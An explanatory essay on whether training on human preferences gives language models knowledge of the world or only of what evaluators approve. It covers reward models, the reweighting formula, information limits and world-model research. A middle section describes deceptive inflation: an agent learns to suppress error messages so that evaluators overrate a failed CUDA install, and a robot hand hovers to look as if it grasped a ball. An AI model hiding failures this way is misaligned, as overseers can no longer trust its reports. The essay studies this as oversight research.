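# Does training on human preferences teach a model about the world, or only about what people approve of?

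## What does preference training do, and what is the dispute about?

Preference training is a late stage in building chatbots and many image and video generators. An evaluator picks the best of two or more outputs, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what evaluators prefer. The evaluator may be a person or another model standing in for a person. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI named when it announced ChatGPT in 2022.

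A person's choice between two answers is primarily evidence about that person. It can also carry information about the world, since people often prefer true answers. The dispute is over whether training on many such choices gives a model internal states that represent the world, or teaches it only what its evaluators will accept. Another position is that the model learned most of what it knows before preference training began.

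A user might ask a chatbot how to stop a nosebleed. The first-aid advice is to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose. Many people learned as children to tilt the head back, which is wrong because it sends blood down the throat. An evaluator may well believe the popular answer.

### From text predictor to chatbot

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they train a network with random settings to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a passage about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute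 for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model could already supply the name, and the visible change after further training is in the form of the reply.

A base model's training data probably included both the folk remedy for nosebleeds and the first-aid advice. Which one the model produces depends on the text it is continuing, such as a thread of home remedies or a nursing manual.

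The next step is instruction tuning. Developers train the model, still by next-word prediction, on example questions with good answers so that it produces similar answers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers from a team of about 40 contractors. At this stage the model learns to imitate answers, and nobody has yet compared one answer with another.

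To collect preferences, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare per prompt. The contractors could have written more demonstrations instead, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and the evaluators' choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry model:

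$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices evaluators made.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so no particular score marks an answer as true, or even as acceptable. If "tilt your head back" scores one point above "lean forward" as advice for a nosebleed, the model predicts that people will prefer the folk remedy in about 73 of 100 comparisons, but the formula has no term for whether either method stops the bleeding.

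The choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for contractors whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% for contractors whose comparisons were not. The small drop suggests that a reward model learns something more general than the tastes of particular people, though all of these contractors worked on the same project from the same instructions.

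In the reinforcement learning step the chatbot writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads these answers. The quantity to maximize is, on average over prompts and answers,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability that the model gave it before this step. The second term is a penalty for drift. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was costs about $2.3\beta$ in reward, and the developer chooses $\beta$. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in, and hard optimization against a stand-in finds answers that score well and are bad.

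The penalty also keeps the finished chatbot close to the model it started from. If the starting model gave a remedy almost no probability, training the chatbot to recommend it often incurs a large penalty, even if evaluators would have liked it. In their preferred version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary pre-training text during reinforcement learning, the step that optimizes for approval, because without this the model got worse on several public language tests.

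*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains on the pairs directly. It needs no separate reward model because it uses a mathematical link between a reward and the model that would be optimal for it. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. According to Lambert, DPO is simpler than RLHF but produced no clearly influential models until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step). The change matters little to the dispute about knowledge, because DPO keeps the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry assumption. An evaluator who believes in tilting the head back therefore skews the training in the same way.

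### What evaluators judge, and how much they can check

The usual criteria are that an answer should be helpful, honest and harmless. These conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had the people who produced the training data put helpfulness first, and the people who did the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They did not try to measure honesty, because that would have meant comparing what the model said with what it "believed", and they had no way of reading its beliefs. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements were correct.

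Human raters can reward false answers even when they are told to value truth. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check much. The workers often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere, which are about the easiest falsehoods to catch. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

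A preferred answer can also be false even when the evaluator is careful. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often just better than the alternatives on screen. If two drafts both tell a user with a nosebleed to tilt the head back, the evaluator may pick the kinder one. That choice correctly records which draft is better, but it also counts in favor of a false remedy.

Many developers now use models to do some of the judging. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions given to one such judge. In one task, the judge decides whether a response is harmful. In another, it is given a Reddit question with two answers and predicts which one readers would upvote. The instructions mention that people upvote what is helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining, but they don't mention accuracy. A chatbot trained on these predictions learns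 from a model's estimate of readers' approval, which is itself only an indirect sign of whether an answer is right.

An outcome-checked reward comes from testing the result, for example by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lambert's book uses the field's term for training on such rewards, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This works where someone has an answer key, as with a multiple-choice exam question about nosebleeds. A worried parent's message mostly has no answer key, because the reply needs tone and judgement as well as the right remedy.

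The training recipes of 2025 and 2026 combine these methods. Tülu 3, whose makers published its full recipe in late 2024, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then outcome-checked rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, relied more on outcome-checked training, with a long run of it first and reward models for general preferences added near the end. For several 2026 models, the developers trained specialist versions for different domains, then distilled them into one model. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the newest models' comparison data comes from people and how much from AI judges.

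No leading model is trained on preferences alone, which limits what anyone can infer about preference training from a finished chatbot. If the chatbot gives the right advice on nosebleeds, it could have learned it from a web page, a contractor's demonstration, a preference comparison or an answer key.

### A model that tracks a board it never saw

A world representation here means an internal state that carries information about how things are and that the model uses because it carries that information. The standard example comes from a small language model that plays a board game.

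In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Every move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of one's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. To test for memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens on the square C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

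The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The probe predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model got about 26% wrong. This is some evidence that the probe wasn't working out the board by itself from the list of moves.

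A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations in the middle of a game until the probe's output changed for one square. The model's predictions then shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Predictions from the unaltered activations averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model cannot have been recalling positions from its training games.

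*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with an analogy. You hear legal Othello moves called out, go to look, and find two kinds of seeds on a grid, arranged exactly like your current game. In this analogy, Li and colleagues moved a seed and heard a different call.

The result has held up, with one correction to how the activations represent the board. Li and colleagues could not read the board well with a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-ran the probes and compared them with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The linear probe scored 0.745, below the baseline, when it had to label each square black, white or empty, but 0.986 when the labels were "mine", "theirs" or empty from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe can therefore read the board,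 because the model encodes it relative to whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) also reports board features in seven language models trained on the game.

But this representation came from prediction. No evaluator preferred one move to another, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) stresses that the model was trained only to name a valid next move, not to win. Othello-GPT shows that a network can build an internal representation of the board from move lists alone. It doesn't show whether training on approval can do anything similar, and Othello is easy to model because it has only 64 squares and exact rules.

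### The views, and the questions they run together

According to the approval-only view, preference training teaches a model only what evaluators accept. Casper and colleagues supply the main premise. The reward model learns from human approval, with no independent measure of what is good, so a chatbot can earn reward by exploiting any difference between what people approve of and what is good. Their argument is about incentives and behaviour. The approval-only view includes the further claim that whatever preference training adds inside the model is about evaluators. If evaluators like the folk remedy, on this view the model has learned a fact about them and nothing about nosebleeds.

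The world-representation view is that preference training can itself give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. If the evaluators are nurses who look things up, the answers they prefer across thousands of medical questions will have little in common except being right. The model would then get more reward by using an internal state that tracks whether an answer is right, so training would strengthen its reliance on that state. The view claims only that this can happen with decent evaluators, and a defender can admit that training with careless ones would have a different result.

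On the two-source view, knowledge of the world comes from pre-training, and preference training governs which of it the model expresses. Lambert quotes a well-known statement of this view from the paper *LIMA*: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". He has a milder version, which he calls elicitation, and compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis from which a good team gets a lot of speed over a season without replacing it. He thinks *LIMA* overstates the case, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. He now expects even elicitation to hold only for lighter training recipes. The gains from reinforcement learning are evidence against any claim that later training is superficial. They are weaker evidence against the two-source view of preference training, because they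 come from rewards that check whether the answer is correct.

These views partly conflict, but they also address different questions. Suppose someone trains a probe on a finished chatbot and finds an internal state that separates sound first-aid advice from unsound advice.

One question is where the state came from. If the same probe works on the base model, the state arose in pre-training, and preference training at most preserved it.

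Another question is what the model's internal state represents. It might track what stops nosebleeds or what evaluators think stops nosebleeds. The two coincide for most medical advice, so cases where the popular answer is false are useful for telling them apart. Even then, philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

The remaining question is whether a chatbot uses what it represents about the world when it answers. It could contain a state that marks "lean forward" as correct and still tell the user to tilt back, because that answer earned more reward. To find out, researchers would need an intervention like the one on Othello-GPT, in which they change the state and see whether the advice changes.

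The two-source view is mostly about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it is used, and hardly addresses the content of that knowledge. The approval-only view is about the content of whatever preference training adds. Both could be true of the same chatbot, which could have learned about nosebleeds from the web and later learned what people like to hear about them. The world-representation view links content to origin, so supporting it requires evidence that preference training helped produce the chatbot's representation of the world.

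Better behaviour after preference training does not settle the dispute. On tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the source text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model. Several explanations could fit this result. Evaluators may have marked down the inventions they could spot, so the model learned to avoid inventions they would notice. The base model may already have been able to tell what was in the text but not been trained to stick to it. Or training may have caused some internal state to track what the source contains. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' demonstrations.

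## How much can approval tell a model about facts?

Evaluators' choices give a chatbot a limited amount of information, because a choice between two answers conveys very little and evaluators can't pass on what they didn't see or don't know. For standard RLHF, an exact formula describes what an ideally trained chatbot would do with that information.

### Approval reweights the answers a model already gives

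If the reinforcement learning step finds the best possible trade-off between reward and the drift penalty, the chatbot's new probability for an answer is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an application of Bayes's rule. The starting model is the prior, the reward term takes the place of the evidence, and the trained chatbot is the posterior.

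*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Some algebra turns the quantity to maximize into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers is from $\pi^*$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot, so the chatbot does best by matching $\pi^*$, which makes the second term zero.

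Suppose a base model answers a question about nosebleeds by recommending leaning forward with probability 0.6 and tilting the head back with probability 0.4. Evaluators score the false answer, tilting back, one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of the false answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.4 to 2.96, while the weight of the true answer stays at 0.6. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the false answer a probability of about 0.83.

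In terms of odds, a one-point gap means that evaluators favour tilting back by about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, training would multiply the base model's odds by that figure. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it multiplies them by the figure's square, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. Either way, the new odds are proportional to the old ones. If the base model had given the folk remedy a probability of only 0.01, the same rewards with $\beta$ at 0.5 would have raised it to about 0.07, and the chatbot would still recommend leaning forward 93% of the time, even though most evaluators prefer tilting back.

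The drift penalty protects the base model's odds. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the chatbot would always tell people to tilt back, whatever the base model had learned. A small $\beta$ has nearly the same effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the folk remedy that started with a probability of 0.01 ends above 0.99.

Training on approval can also make a model more likely to state a fact that the base model rarely states. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001, and well-informed evaluators score it three points above the usual mistake. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training raises that probability to about 0.29. But in practice, evaluators can only reward an answer they are shown, and this one appears in about one in a thousand drafts.

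An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, but language models give almost every string of text some probability. If the base model gets each step of a twenty-step derivation right half the time, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the whole derivation right. If training made correct derivations common, that would fit the formula and would also look like a new ability.

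The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit drift penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the drift, a pattern Anthropic's researchers had found. The formula also covers only the probabilities of outputs. It fits the two-source view's account of behaviour well, but many different changes inside a network could produce the same reweighting.

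### A few kilobytes of opinion

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A set of 100,000 comparisons therefore carries at most 12.5 kilobytes, about the size of 2,000 words of plain text. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine outputs, the ranking produced 36 pairs but carried at most 18.5 bits, because nine items have only 362,880 possible orders. If contractors had ranked nine outputs for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts, the rankings would have carried at most about 76 kilobytes in total.

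Disagreement between evaluators lowers these figures. Korbak and colleagues quote a 68% agreement rate from one earlier project. Two people would agree that often if each departed at random from a shared judgement one time in five. Under that assumption, each comparison carries about 0.28 bits about the shared judgement, so 100,000 comparisons carry about 3.5 kilobytes.

Pre-training datasets contain trillions of words. One trillion words takes up about six terabytes, nearly 500 million times as much as the 12.5 kilobytes from 100,000 comparisons. Text is repetitive, so this ratio overstates the difference in information, but even if the text could be compressed to a hundredth of its size, it would still be nearly 5 million times as large. A model could not learn medicine from 100,000 comparisons if it had to learn each fact from them.

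A small amount of preference data can still select among things a model has already learned. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of a million. If a base model can continue text like either a home-remedies thread or a nursing manual, a modest number of comparisons might make it write more like the manual, which would change its answers to thousands of medical questions at once.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The researchers estimated how much shorter the program gets when it can call on a trained model whose size doesn't count. The program may contain examples, a prompt or some extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they looked for short ones that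 work, which gives an upper limit on its length. They studied mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

This supports the claim from *LIMA* that later training mostly brings out existing knowledge, but later training also made the abilities much easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance they could from models that had only been pre-trained. They matched that performance with far shorter programs when they started from the finished versions of those models. However, the later training included more than preference training.

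However many bits the comparisons provide, they favour the answers that evaluators believe are right, even when those answers are wrong. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't teach a model to prefer the truth to what its evaluators believe. If the model does end up preferring the truth, something else must be the reason, such as a base model that already represents truth in a form that is easy to use.

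Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, derives a limit on feedback in general. Cao models a person as a channel with two stages, in which what the person wants shapes a judgement and the judgement shapes the feedback. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely things the person might want, any wrong guess is a complete failure, and the feedback can carry $C$ bits. Then

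$$\text{error rate} \geq 1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possibilities and four bits of feedback, a learner must fail at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels cannot lower this minimum failure rate. That holds only if $C$ caps the total information that feedback gives about a given target, and asking more people can raise the cap when their mistakes are independent. If each evaluator independently makes a mistake one time in five, a majority of nine is right about 98% of the time. But if most evaluators share a mistake, such as believing in tilting the head back for a nosebleed, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

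### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Well-informed evaluators can also reward the wrong thing because they didn't see enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and because evaluators believed it had grasped the ball, the training rewarded hovering.

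Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the general theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They start with evaluators who see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlimited comparisons from these evaluators determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant added to every value, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. An evaluator who sees only part of what happens forms a belief about the whole and judges by the average value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats this judgement as if it were based on what actually happened, so it trains the model to produce events that look good to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same problem.

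In their main example, an agent installs software while evaluators read its log. It installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or with a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success either way, and people rate a hidden failure slightly worse than a visible one. When the log shows only the driver installation, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped after the driver, which would be worth 1 point.

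| | Errors logged | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that CUDA installs | 50% | 50% |
| True value if it installs | 11 | 11 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Evaluators' estimate after a failure | −4 | 0.4 |
| True average value | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average value as evaluators see it | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Training on these judgements favours the agent that hides its errors. With these values, logging errors would earn more reward only if evaluators put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Their 10% estimate also goes out of date as training succeeds, because once the agent always hides errors, a log that shows only the driver always means a failure. Comparisons collected earlier still reflect the old estimate.

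Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows it when evaluators overestimate its results by more, on average, than those of the truly best policy, and it also looks better to them than that policy does. The definition concerns the effect on evaluators' beliefs and doesn't require the agent to intend deception.

Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which a policy makes evaluators underestimate it less but reduces the real value of what it does. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan next week's. In their software example, installing another package successfully normally produces no log message, and people dislike long logs. If evaluators suspect that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation, training favours an agent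 that prints a long log anyway. If they are too trusting, it favours an agent that skips the installation and prints nothing.

Lang and colleagues study idealized evaluators, with consistent beliefs and values, in a setting where each state of the world always produces the same observation. They prove that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy is not one RLHF favours, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and Forré also cite experiments in which trained models misled real people who lacked time or expertise.

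### Correcting for what evaluators believed

If developers knew what evaluators believed had happened, they could treat approval as approval of that, rather than of what actually happened. Praise for the hovering robot hand would then count as praise for grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF failed every time, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three.

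Knowing what evaluators believe isn't always enough to infer what they value. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so evaluators' choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value to success without suppression, and still predict every choice correctly. Those values would give the agent a reason to keep suppressing errors.

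The general condition is that any two goals ranking behaviour differently must lead to different choices. Formally, if two candidate goals disagree about anything that can happen, the difference between them must have a nonzero average under the evaluators' beliefs for at least one possible observation. If this holds and developers know those beliefs, they can recover the true goal from unlimited comparisons, again up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs then causes only a small error in the recovered goal.

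People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a program did, so Lang and Forré replace complete histories of its behavior with features that people care about. In one example, evaluators judge each block of code by whether it has a security vulnerability or a syntax error, and whether it is simple and valid. They miss a vulnerability in one block. If they never notice a vulnerability in any block, their feedback is compatible with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities.

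Adding one block in which evaluators notice a vulnerability solves the problem, even though they still miss the vulnerability in the other block. Suppose they give 2 points to a valid block without a vulnerability and −3 to a valid block with one they can see. The vulnerability must lower the score by 5 points, so a learner can subtract 5 from the score of the block where evaluators missed it. Evaluators must therefore sometimes recognize each kind of problem that can occur, but they need not recognize every instance.

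But to make that subtraction, the learner has to know that the block contains a vulnerability. The feedback shows how much people mind vulnerabilities, but the learner has to get the ability to find them elsewhere. Similarly, a learner that knew evaluators wanted a nosebleed to stop, and knew they believed tilting the head back would stop it, could treat their approval as support for stopping the bleeding. It would still need its own information about which method works. Approval corrected in this way can direct a model to use its knowledge of the world, but the model must already have that knowledge.

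Lang and Forré suggest that a capable model's internal representations could supply the true features, and that an earlier version of the model, or one prompted to think like a typical evaluator, could stand in for people's beliefs. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

Evaluators' beliefs also include forecasts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) describes two short walks across a grid, one towards a goal and one away from it. Each step earns the same reward, so the walks have earned equal reward so far. A common model of preferences in reinforcement learning therefore predicts that people will be indifferent between them. People probably prefer the walk towards the goal, because they can see where each is heading. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to such choices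 mostly learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. Its scores then reflect what the evaluators expect to happen next.

### Judging before or after the consequences

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think that these expectations limit what a model can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that in RLHF an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its effects, which they call human prejudgement. If the expert underrates a strategy, it gets a low reward and training makes it rarer. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. In the reweighting formula with $\beta$ at 0.5, if evaluators wrongly score a treatment three points below its rival, training cuts its odds relative to the rival's by a factor of about 400, however well it works.

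Silver and Sutton argue from history that a model needs contact with the world. A model trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and observing results, and Silver and Sutton think a model must do the same. They propose "grounded rewards", which come from measured effects such as exam results, heart rate or the strength of a material.

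One reply is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Many people who couldn't write a clear explanation of nosebleeds can tell which of two explanations is clearer. The model is then limited by what evaluators can recognize, which may be far better than what they could write. This reply is weaker when the question is which treatment works, because reading two pieces of first-aid advice doesn't reveal which one stops the bleeding.

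Evaluators can also use tools. An evaluator who consults a first-aid manual passes on some of what its writers knew. Lang and Forré survey work in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite studies of debate, in which models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In these studies, training the debaters to be persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth. Other researchers train reward models only on cases that people can judge reliably and rely on them to generalize to harder ones. These methods increase how much a model can learn about facts from approval, but critiques help only if people can tell good ones from bad, and success on the harder cases depends on how the reward model generalizes, which the human judgements alone don't determine.

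Silver and Sutton accept that human feedback can be grounded. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and someone with a headache can report how much it hurts. They object to judging a recipe or a treatment in advance. A parent who reports an hour later whether a nosebleed stopped gives the kind of feedback they want.

Such reports can still mislead. Most nosebleeds stop on their own, so many parents who tilted their child's head back will report success, and only comparing the two methods would show the difference. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes "likes", which are real events but also a form of approval. A chatbot that learned from likes given after the fact could still learn to please people, so the timing of a signal matters less than whether a false answer would change it.

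Outcome-checked rewards do well by that standard where they are available. Under the same reweighting formula, if a check against an answer key gives 1 point for leaning forward and none for tilting back, the base model from the earlier example gives the true answer with probability 0.92. Evaluators' approval had raised the probability of the false one to 0.83. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, as a comparison does, but the bit is about whether the answer is correct, and a computer can produce huge numbers of verdicts. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that achieved a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. One verdict on each of those 100 million would total up to 12.5 megabytes, a thousand times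 the limit for 100,000 human comparisons.

Checks of this kind are only as good as the answer keys and software tests that people write. Code can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability that nobody thought to test for. Accurate rewards also don't determine what a model will aim at. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes agrees with them about the kind of AI that is coming but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make it follow human commands or care about human welfare.

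## Would a model that only sought approval still need to know the world?

A model trained only to win approval may still need to know a lot about the world, because approval often depends on facts. Suppose a nurse checks every first-aid answer against a manual. She approves of leaning forward for a nosebleed and rejects tilting the head back. To predict her verdict, a model needs some way to tell what the manual advises.

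The model could memorize the nurse's verdict on a single question. But with thousands of questions, many of them new, it would predict her verdicts better if it could work out what she would find than if it knew only her tastes.

The value of this knowledge depends on how often evaluators check. Suppose the popular answer to a question is false, and an evaluator approves of the true answer if she checks and the popular one if she doesn't. If she checks 80% of the time, she approves of the true answer four times as often as the popular one. If she checks 30% of the time, she approves of the popular answer 70% of the time, so a chatbot gets the most approval by always giving that answer and gains nothing from knowing the truth. A reward model would still gain something from knowing it, because it has to predict her choices, and she would sometimes approve of the true answer but never of an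 unpopular false one.

This argument shows that knowledge of the world can help a model win approval, but it leaves open whether shortcuts would work as well. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind give conditions under which an agent needs information about its environment to do well.

### Good decisions when conditions change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as whether to label a patient high-risk. The agent's environment consists of variables that influence one another, such as an infection that causes a fever. The agent observes some of these variables, and its score depends on its decision and the environment. Someone then intervenes on the variables, for example by clearing the infection, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to decide well in the new conditions without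 further training. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" assumes that an agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also assumes that the agent does well under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value without reference to the other variables, and under every random mixture of these interventions. For almost all environments that fit these assumptions, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of its score, including how they influence one another and with what probabilities. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact. If the agent falls slightly short, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall,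 and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The proof finds the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. In a simplified example, each patient on a ward randomly gets one of two drugs. One always causes a fever and the other clears an infection. The agent knows the proportions and has to predict whether a patient has a fever, so it should predict "fever" when more than half of the patients have one. Suppose it switches to predicting "fever" once more than 37.5% of patients get the fever-causing drug. At that point half of all patients have a fever, so the remaining 12.5% must be among the 62.5% who got the other drug, which is a fifth of that group. An observer who sees only the agent's predictions can therefore work out that a fifth of patients still have a fever when their infection is cleared. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points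 determine the whole network of causes.

When the score is an evaluator's approval, the theorem covers only what causes that approval. If the nurse consults a manual, how nosebleeds work is one of those causes, because it affects what the manual recommends. But it has no effect on the approval of an evaluator who learned as a child to tilt the head back and never checks. An agent could win this evaluator's approval in all conditions by knowing what the evaluator believes.

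The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the knowledge an agent needs. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. Such an agent would fail in some of the changed conditions.

### Tasks with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The agent follows multi-step instructions, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

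They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent doesn't act randomly. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate any transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

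$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how the proof works, imagine a button that sometimes opens a door. The agent must press it 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 30, the door opens on about 30% of presses. If the agent's success rate can fall up to 10% short of the best possible, the formula puts this estimate within about five percentage points of the truth. Goals with more steps give tighter estimates, so even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if, on long enough tasks, its success rate stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible.

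The theorem applies however the agent works inside, even if it is an enormous lookup table. It shows that the agent's choices contain information about the world. Since a network computes its choices from its activations, the activations must contain that information too. But as Richens and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information for anything in particular, such as planning. So it doesn't establish a world representation like the one in Othello-GPT, where changing the internal state changed the predicted moves.

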